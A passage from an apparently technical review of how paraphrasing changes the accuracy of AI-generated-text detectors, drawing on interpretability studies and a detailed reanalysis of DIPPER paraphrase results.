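Here σ sets negative values to zero, and the W and b terms are fitted. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate copies, and the second keeps h sparse. Each entry of h is a feature that is ideally active for one recognisable property of the text.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a general language model, to find features that separate human from machine text. To interpret a feature, they added its direction to the model's internal state while it generated text, then had GPT-4o describe how the text changed. The most widely useful features were associated with long-winded introductions, repetition, formality and needlessly complex sentences. Features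 sensitive to the alterations in RAID overlapped little with those important for detection, though one that picks out GPT-3.5 and its successors was very sensitive to sentence length. These features come from Gemma's representations of the texts, so another detector may use none of them.

Feature names can also be wrong. Kuznetsov and colleagues linked one feature to complex writing, but a public catalogue describes it as one for mathematical expressions.

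Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a particular detector in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained Gemma-2-2b to detect machine text, fitted autoencoders to the trained detector's layers, and had a language model describe each of the autoencoders' features. They kept only features whose descriptions could be used to predict where the feature would be active, and fitted a small classifier to these features. On four test sets, the classifier's AUROC was 0.6 to 3.2 points (out of 100) below the full detector's. It also did badly where the detector did badly, as expected if it approximates the detector well.

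They then checked the descriptions with controlled edits. They set each feature to zero and recorded the change in the detector's log-odds. Separately, they asked a language model to reword the text to remove only the property in the description, and recorded the change again. On peer reviews, the two measures ranked the features similarly (ρ = 0.80) and agreed in sign for 99% of them. Agreement was weaker on general text (ρ = 0.62, with the same sign for 73% of features). There, the rewording also changed features it wasn't meant to change. The targeted features moved by 0.63 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.27.

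The peer-review features are narrow. One responds to the word "thorough", which appeared in about 80,000 machine-written reviews and fewer than 10,000 human ones. Another responds to a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in more than 54,000 machine-written reviews and 11 human ones. A strong feature for human reviews was "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion. These are all surface features, and a paraphraser that changes "thorough" to "careful" and drops the bold headings would remove the first two signals.

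A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal space that separates two kinds of text. For *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) averaged each text's internal vectors at every layer of GPT-Neo, fitted a logistic regression per layer, and used its weights as the direction. A text's feature at each layer is the cosine similarity between its averaged vector and that layer's direction. To interpret a direction, they passed it through the part of the model that turns internal vectors into word probabilities. The words nearest the machine end included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" in all four language models they tried.

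Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also measured how much of the signal such words explain. A classifier that counted a few surface patterns suggested by the directions had an AUROC of 88 to 91 on DetectRL and 76 to 82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text. They report that the full method adds 13 to 24 points, but this can hold only for MIRAGE, because the counts leave at most 12 points to gain on DetectRL. A few word and punctuation patterns therefore account for most of the method's performance on DetectRL.

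### Remove a property and measure again

A direction can correlate with a detector's score even if the detector doesn't need it. A stronger test is to remove the direction from the embeddings and measure performance again. The simplest way to remove it is by projection. If a text's embedding is (3, 4) and the unwanted property lies along the first axis, the embedding becomes (0, 4).

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, tested whether a detector relies on each of ten linguistic properties, such as sentence length and the depth of the grammatical tree. For each property, they applied a method called LEACE to a set of sentences labelled for that property. LEACE finds the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the label better than a constant guess. They then trained a logistic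 regression on the edited RoBERTa embeddings of human and machine texts from one domain and tested it on others.

Kuznetsov and colleagues erased individual linguistic properties from the embeddings a detector uses and measured how its accuracy changed. Erasing the top-level structure of the sentence raised average accuracy on new domains from 73.0% to 75.1%. For individual pairs of domains and generators, erasing a property changed accuracy by between −8.5 and +13 points. Erasing tense or the number of the subject made no real difference, but erasing the ability to spot errors in sentence structure made detection worse on text from unfamiliar generators. They conclude that global sentence structure separates human from AI text differently in each domain, so a classifier that learns it in one domain makes errors in another.

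They also tried deleting whole groups of embedding coordinates, which improved accuracy more in some cases. But in BERT, a related model, that deletion damaged many properties at once. The score on a test for sentence length fell from 73.8 to 44.1, and the score on a test for individual words fell from 24.5 to 8.4. Removing a feature shows whether a detector relies on it only if the removal leaves other features mostly intact.

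Kuznetsov and colleagues did not test paraphrased text, but their method extends to it easily. Let A be a detector's AUROC and A* its AUROC after the removal of one property, each measured on the original machine texts M and on the paraphrases M′. The part of the paraphrase effect that runs through the property is

[A(M′) − A(M)] − [A*(M′) − A*(M)]

Suppose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 after paraphrasing, but only from 0.86 to 0.85 once LEACE has removed sentence length from the embeddings. The drop shrinks by 0.09, so nine tenths of the loss was due to sentence length. The original classifier has to stay fixed, because retraining it after the removal, as Kuznetsov and colleagues did, shows what a classifier can still learn from the embeddings instead of what the original detector used. LEACE removes only information that a linear classifier could use, so a deeper network might still recover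 sentence length.

### Predicted responses to paraphrasing

The table lists predictions based on the results of these tests. The predictions follow from the mechanisms described so far, and for most rows nobody has run both the test and the paraphrase on the same detector.

| Result of the test | Prediction for plain paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| Human-style line breaks lower machine scores well beyond the placebo | The paraphraser's formatting decides. One-sided AUROC rises if it joins paragraphs and falls if it adds breaks |
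| Synonyms lower machine scores a lot, and shuffling sentences does little | AUROC falls if the paraphraser picks less predictable words and rises, one-sided, if it picks more predictable ones |
| Shuffling sentences lowers machine scores more than synonyms do | AUROC holds under sentence-by-sentence rewording and falls if the paraphraser moves, splits or merges sentences |
| A DIPPER pass with both settings at 0 raises the scores of human text | One-sided AUROC holds or rises, two-sided AUROC falls, and the detector flags more paraphrased human texts |
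| The strongest internal features are single words or Markdown marks | AUROC falls, and falls further as the paraphraser changes more words |
| No edit moves the scores, and the original AUROC is high | AUROC holds |
| No edit moves the scores, and the original AUROC is near 0.5 | AUROC stays near 0.5, which is not robustness |

Existing data allow a rough check of two rows. Binoculars fits the second, because its AUROC rose after DIPPER and fell after back-translation, and its scores for human text moved in the same directions. RADAR is a partial counterexample to the sixth. Synonyms, extra spaces and paragraph breaks hardly lowered its AUROC, and its one-sided AUROC held after DIPPER (0.87 to 0.86), as that row predicts. But its two-sided AUROC fell to 0.79. Some property of DIPPER's output raises RADAR's scores for human text, and none of the edits tested so far changes that property.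 Negative results from a set of edits rule out only the properties that were edited.

### When a result doesn't carry over

The probe's macro-F1 ranked Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections in nearly the same order as the HC3 detector's net ARS did (ρ = 0.939). Part of that agreement is coincidental. In IDMGSP the detector relies heavily on formatting but in the reverse direction, which puts the collection at the bottom of the ranking. Ranking the collections by the size of the effect, regardless of sign, gives a ρ of 0.84, which is still high for a test that never runs the detector.

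The same probe did not predict which collections produce classifiers that fail on other benchmarks. The correlation with the loss of performance was −0.164, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten data points. The ARS did no better. Researchers can therefore use a probe to choose which formatting edits to try, but not to predict how well a detector will do on unfamiliar text.

Results from one version of a detector don't carry over to another. When Shill and Nandi replaced letters in the machine texts with lookalikes from other alphabets, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose by 0.230 with GPT-2 as the scoring model and fell by 0.304 with GPT-Neo, even though the formula was the same. The test therefore has to use the same model and settings as the paraphrase study.

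A more serious problem is that a feature can point to machine text in one setting and to human text in another. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, compared ordinary machine text with imitations of a particular writer. For the imitations, they continued the training of three language models on books by seven authors, among them Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages from the same authors. These are AUROCs, multiplied by 100, for one generator of each kind:

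| Detector | Ordinary text by Cohere's model | Literary imitations by Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 98.8 | 8.7 |
| Log-likelihood | 93.1 | 9.2 |
| Entropy | 31.8 | 76.2 |

On the imitations, Fast-DetectGPT ranked the human passage as more machine-like in over nine pairs out of ten, so reversing its score would make it a good detector again. Gao and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Detectors of this kind rely on human text being more varied than machine text, but the imitations were more varied and less coherent than the originals.

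To find the feature responsible, one study searched GPT-2's internal vectors for the direction w along which the gap between machine and human text reverses most strongly between ordinary writing and imitations. If v_G is the difference between a machine and a human text in ordinary writing and v_S is the same difference in the imitations, the product (w·v_G)(w·v_S) is negative when the two gaps have opposite signs. The direction that makes the sum of these products as negative as possible is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the differences, so it can be computed directly. Over 45 subsets of the data, the correlation between the size of the gap along this direction and detector performance was below −0.77 for six of the seven detectors and about +0.6 for the seventh, entropy.

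To test whether a detector relies on the reversing direction, they shuffled the tokens of two human texts to many different degrees, measured by Kendall's τ, and chose the 50 variants with the highest and the 50 with the lowest values along that direction. Shuffling removes meaning and authorship, so a detector that separates the two sets must depend on something close to that direction. Six detectors separated the sets in the expected order and entropy separated them in reverse, which matched which detectors lost AUROC and which gained it on the imitations. It is less certain how closely the test predicts the size of the change, because the paper gives the share of trials with a correlation above 0.7 as 90% in its introduction and 78% in its results section.

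Paraphrasing can lower a detector's AUROC on one kind of text and raise it on another, even when the detector relies on the same feature for both, because the feature's link to machine authorship can reverse. A paraphraser that makes machine text less predictable would greatly lower Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on ordinary text. On literary imitations, the AUROC is already close to zero and could barely fall, but a paraphraser that replaced the imitations with smooth, predictable prose could raise it a lot. The controlled edits and the paraphrase comparison therefore need to use the same kind of writing, by the same generators.

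## A worked diagnosis: three classifiers, the same paraphrased texts

Saito and colleagues ran three trained classifiers on machine text before and after paraphrasing it with DIPPER. AUROC rose for one classifier, fell or stayed level for another, and for the third fell on news summaries and rose on essays. Their tables rule out several causes of this disagreement, but more than one explanation remains possible.

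The paper is mainly about PUPPET, a method that fine-tunes a language model to write text that is both easier to detect and better at its task. The baseline, called Vanilla, is ordinary output from the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and Qwen3, and it shows the effect of plain paraphrasing. Both models answered "explain like I'm five" questions, summarised groups of news articles and wrote essays for IELTS, an English exam, with 200 test prompts per task.

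OpenAI's detector is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on output from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *roberta-base-openai-detector* listing. Fakespot's *RoBERTa-base AI Text Detector*, which Saito and colleagues call FakeSpotAI, is also a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Fakespot trained its related APOLLO detectors on as much data as it could collect. The third classifier is MAGE. These are the AUROCs, multiplied by 100, before and after DIPPER:

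| Detector | Generator | Answers | News summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Llama-3 | rose from 97.1 | 92.8 before | 87.0 → 92.9 |
| OpenAI | Qwen3 | rose from 93.7 | rose from 83.3 | 66.6 → 90.3 |
| MAGE | Llama-3 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 97.2 → 86.9 | 89.4 → 94.0 |
| MAGE | Qwen3 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 97.5 → 89.1 | 91.3 → 94.5 |
| FakeSpotAI | Llama-3 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 97.8 | 99.7 → 95.9 |
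| FakeSpotAI | Qwen3 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 98.9 | 98.9 → 94.5 |

Neither the detector nor the kind of writing alone determines whether paraphrasing raises or lowers AUROC. MAGE's AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others. On the same essays, AUROC rose for MAGE and OpenAI's detector but fell for FakeSpotAI. The choice of generator seems to matter least, since the direction is the same for both generators wherever the table reports both.

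### What the design rules out

Saito and colleagues used the same DIPPER settings (60/60) throughout, so lighter paraphrasing on one task cannot explain the differences. Because they report each generator separately, a changing mix of generators cannot explain them either. They paraphrased only the machine texts, so any change in AUROC comes from the scores of those texts.

The classifiers also seem to have scored the same paraphrases. Saito and colleagues list a quality score for the paraphrased texts beside each detector's AUROC, and the scores beside MAGE and FakeSpotAI match in five of six cases. The exception is Qwen3's news summaries, where ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap with a reference text) is 23.1 beside FakeSpotAI and 23.5 beside MAGE. Either DIPPER ran twice on those summaries or one figure is an error. A difference that small could hardly explain MAGE's 8.4-point loss there.

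A loss of writing quality is a more plausible explanation. DIPPER lowered the grade of Qwen3's essays from 7.63 to 5.85 on the nine-point IELTS scale, much as it did Llama-3's, and a classifier might well respond to worse prose. In Park and colleagues' editing experiment, professional polishing made human manuscripts look more human to MAGE, which suggests that a loss of polish should make text look more machine-like. That is consistent with the rise on essays but not with the fall on news summaries, which also lost quality, with ROUGE-L dropping from 26.5 to 23.3 for Llama-3.

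Length and formatting remain possible explanations because DIPPER can change both. Fakespot recommends running a cleaning function on every text before scoring it. Anyone repeating the experiment should clean the originals, the paraphrases and the human texts in the same way, or a change in stray formatting could be mistaken for an effect of rewording.

### The explanation in the paper

Saito and colleagues write that the variation "likely reflects" whether DIPPER's output keeps the features that each detector relies on. In their explanation, detection collapses if those features are surface patterns that rewriting destroys, and holds "when those features are higher-level or incidentally preserved". They ran no experiment to check this. They computed SHAP values for OpenAI's detector to show how PUPPET changes a model's output, but did not compare originals with paraphrases.

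The explanation fits some of the table. MAGE could depend on surface patterns in news summaries, and FakeSpotAI could depend on something more durable in the answers. But the explanation can only account for AUROC falling or staying the same, and AUROC rose in at least seven of the 18 comparisons. On Qwen3's essays, the AUROC of OpenAI's detector rose from 66.6 to 90.3, whereas keeping all its useful features would only have held it at 66.6.

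The surface-feature account could still hold if some of the features that paraphrasing destroys had made machine text look human to the detector. For example, the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, so removing them from machine text would raise its AUROC. But then destroying surface features could raise or lower AUROC, and nobody could predict which without knowing the features. The account would also require MAGE to rely on surface patterns that help it on news summaries and mislead it on essays. This is possible, because classifiers do behave differently across kinds of writing, but no measurement in the paper supports it.

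### Does each detector have a fixed level for DIPPER's prose?

A simpler explanation doesn't require knowing the features. DIPPER at 60/60 may rewrite so heavily that little of the generator's wording is left, and each detector may give DIPPER's prose a typical range of scores on each kind of writing. If so, for a given detector and kind of writing, AUROC after paraphrasing would be about the same for every generator. It would rise for generators whose original text was harder to detect than DIPPER's prose and fall for those whose text was easier.

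The starting AUROCs fit this well. Excluding OpenAI's detector on Llama-3's news summaries leaves 17 comparisons. Among these, every AUROC that started at 97.1 or below rose, and every one that started at 97.2 or above fell or stayed the same. The 0.1 gap isn't meaningful in itself, because the two figures come from different detectors on different tasks and the cutoff was chosen to fit these results.

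The two generators allow a better test. If DIPPER sets the level, the AUROC on paraphrased Llama-3 text should predict the AUROC on paraphrased Qwen3 text. A rival rule is that paraphrasing changes AUROC by the same number of points for both generators. The table leaves out the answers, where MAGE and FakeSpotAI were at or near 100 throughout:

| Paraphrased Qwen3 text | Measured | Predicted by "same level" | Predicted by "same change" |
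|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, news | 89.1 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| MAGE, essays | 94.5 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| FakeSpotAI, news | 98.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| FakeSpotAI, essays | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| OpenAI, essays | 90.3 | 92.9 | 72.5 |

The rules do equally well in the first four rows because the two generators started within two points of each other. Only the last row distinguishes the rules. There, OpenAI's detector was 20.4 points better on Llama-3's essays than on Qwen3's before paraphrasing, and 2.6 points better afterwards. The "same change" rule does somewhat better if we convert AUROC into the gap between mean scores and add the same amount to both generators' gaps, but its prediction for Qwen3 is then about 78, which is still 12 points too low. The table therefore gives strong evidence that DIPPER brings generators to a common level for one detector on one task, and the other rows neither add to that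 evidence nor contradict it.

Llama-3 and Qwen3 might end at the same AUROC because of what DIPPER leaves in the text rather than what it adds. Both are chat models, and Rivera Soto and colleagues found that current chat models largely share a style. DIPPER might remove what distinguishes the two and leave that shared style behind. This would be a version of the explanation that Saito and colleagues gave.

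Results with a different detector and paraphraser favour the explanation that paraphrasing adds machine-like traces. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-made ideas in long documents, tested Pangram's commercial detector on 1,000 documents, half of them human. The detector scored each document in three forms: the original, an outline extracted from it, and a paraphrase of that outline. Pangram rated almost every human document as AI-written once its outline had been paraphrased. The paraphrases stayed close in meaning to the outlines, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 between embeddings. The human documents had no chat-model style to preserve, so the processing must have added the machine-like wording. But the test paraphrased outlines rather than essays, and extracting the outlines may already have replaced some of the writers' wording.

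The most likely reason DIPPER's prose suits OpenAI's detector is the one Dugan and colleagues gave for the detector's gains on RAID. DIPPER is built on T5, whose text resembles GPT-2's more than Llama-3's text does. FakeSpotAI detected unaltered Llama-3 and Qwen3 text almost perfectly, which suggests that its training data was closer to the output of modern chat models. DIPPER would then move text away from the kind FakeSpotAI was trained on, though this is a guess. An explanation for MAGE would also have to cover why DIPPER's news summaries are so much harder for it to detect than DIPPER's essays.

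### Ceilings and noise

The 17 comparisons contain less information than the clean split suggests. Six of them started at exactly 100.0, so they could only fall or stay the same, whatever the explanation. FakeSpotAI's scores on essays started at 99.7 and 98.9 and could barely rise.

AUROC also moved together for the two generators, so they are not independent observations. Grouping them leaves six detector-task pairs in which AUROC could have risen or fallen: OpenAI's detector on all three tasks, MAGE on news and essays, and FakeSpotAI on essays. AUROC rose in four pairs and fell in the two where it started highest. If the starting level were unrelated to the direction of change, this pattern would still occur by chance one time in fifteen. The evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than 17 successes out of 17 would be.

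Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. When a measurement contains random error, an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low value by a higher one, even if nothing else has changed. The noisier the AUROCs are, the larger this effect. With 200 human and 200 machine essays or summaries, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for an AUROC of 87 and about 0.8 for one of 97. MAGE's drop from 97.2 to 86.9 is five times the standard error of the difference, even if we ignore the pairing of originals and paraphrases, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Noise cannot explain that drop or the 23.7-point rise for OpenAI's detector. It could explain much of MAGE's rise from 91.3 to 94.5 on Qwen3's essays, which is less than twice its standard error. Saito and colleagues mark statistical significance for task quality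 but not for AUROC.

A metric at or near its ceiling can also hide a shift in a detector's scores entirely. Park and colleagues found this with the false positive rate in their study of edited manuscripts. Among the most heavily edited documents, an entropy-based detector flagged 99.6% of the human texts before editing and 99.8% afterwards, although its average score rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. FakeSpotAI's AUROC on answers was 100.0 both before and after DIPPER, which is compatible with a shift of that size or larger. Converting its raw scores to log-odds would show whether they shifted.

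### The pattern in other data

The rule that low starting levels lead to gains does not hold in other experiments with DIPPER. In Shill and Nandi's RAID results, all nine detectors began well under the dividing line, yet four of them lost AUROC. RADAR started highest and fell slightly, while Binoculars started next highest and rose.

OpenAI's classifier lost AUROC under RADAR's T5-based paraphraser, whereas a rule based only on its starting AUROC would have predicted a gain. The comparison is imperfect because that paraphraser was trained to avoid detection.

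These counterexamples don't refute the fixed-level account, because the level can differ between detectors. Log-likelihood may give DIPPER's prose an AUROC of about 0.69 on RAID, in which case its starting AUROC of 0.75 was above its level. But this flexibility lets the account explain any single before-and-after pair once the result is known. It makes a prediction only when the level is estimated from other data, such as another generator's paraphrases. In Saito and colleagues' data, that prediction was correct in the one place where the two rules disagreed.

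The table suggests that the effect of paraphrasing on AUROC depends jointly on the detector and the kind of writing. MAGE shows a large real loss on news, and OpenAI's detector shows a large real gain on Qwen3's essays. The fixed-level account is the better explanation of the gain, but no separate evidence supports either account of the loss.

### Measurements that would decide it

Saito and colleagues did not paraphrase the human texts, report TPR only for unparaphrased text, and did not make controlled edits. The competing explanations predict different results for each:

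| Measurement | Surface features lost, higher-level ones kept | Texts take on DIPPER's own level | Ceilings and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided AUROC, with human texts paraphrased too | Stays high wherever one-sided AUROC held | Falls well below one-sided AUROC, towards 50 | Close to the original AUROC |
| TPR at 1% FPR on paraphrased machine text | Moves in the same direction as AUROC | Similar for both generators, and can fall where AUROC rises | Changes even where AUROC stays at 100 |
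| Synonym substitution in place of DIPPER | Lowers MAGE's machine scores on news much more than on essays | Does not predict what DIPPER will do | Changes no larger than those between two samples of prompts |

The human texts are the most informative of these. On answers, FakeSpotAI's one-sided AUROC is 100.0 after DIPPER, and the first explanation attributes this to features of machine writing that survive paraphrasing. If DIPPER's paraphrases of the human answers scored as high as its paraphrases of the machine answers, the detector would be recognising DIPPER's output. An intermediate result is likely, because two-sided AUROC on RAID fell after DIPPER without reaching 50.

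TPR matters because the most striking gain in the table, from an AUROC of 66.6 to 90.3, could leave the detector catching no more essays than before. Suppose human scores follow N(0, 1) and the scores of Qwen3's essays are also normal with the same variance. An AUROC of 66.6 then corresponds to a TPR of about 4% at 1% FPR. If paraphrasing raises AUROC to 90.3 without changing the spread of the machine scores, TPR rises to 31%. But if paraphrasing also halves their standard deviation, as heavy rewriting into a uniform style might, TPR stays at about 4%. On RAID, Binoculars detected fewer texts after paraphrasing even though its AUROC rose.

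Controlled edits would test the first explanation. The most useful starting point is to make the same synonym edit to news summaries and essays and score both with MAGE, because its weights are fixed and only the writing changes. For OpenAI's detector, formatting is an unlikely cause outside scientific abstracts. Re-wrapping the lines reversed many of its correct decisions on arXiv abstracts, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a net effect of no more than about 5% on peer reviews. Exam essays have no source-file line wrapping, so the effect on them should be closer to the effect on reviews, though paragraph breaks are worth checking.

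An easier test needs no new human data. Saito and colleagues also ran OpenAI's detector on essays by two other sizes of Qwen3. Before paraphrasing, its AUROC was 79.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 66.6 for the 8-billion one and 65.1 for the 14-billion one. If DIPPER brings text to a common level, the detector's AUROC should be near 90 on the paraphrased essays of all three models.

The other test compares the generators directly. Before paraphrasing, the detector scored Llama-3's text above Qwen3's in 77.7% of essay pairs, 72.3% of news summary pairs and 59.0% of answer pairs. After DIPPER, each share should drop to about 50%. If the essay share stayed near 78%, that would mean the paraphrases still carry their generator's style and the similar AUROCs of 92.9 and 90.3 are a coincidence of averaging.
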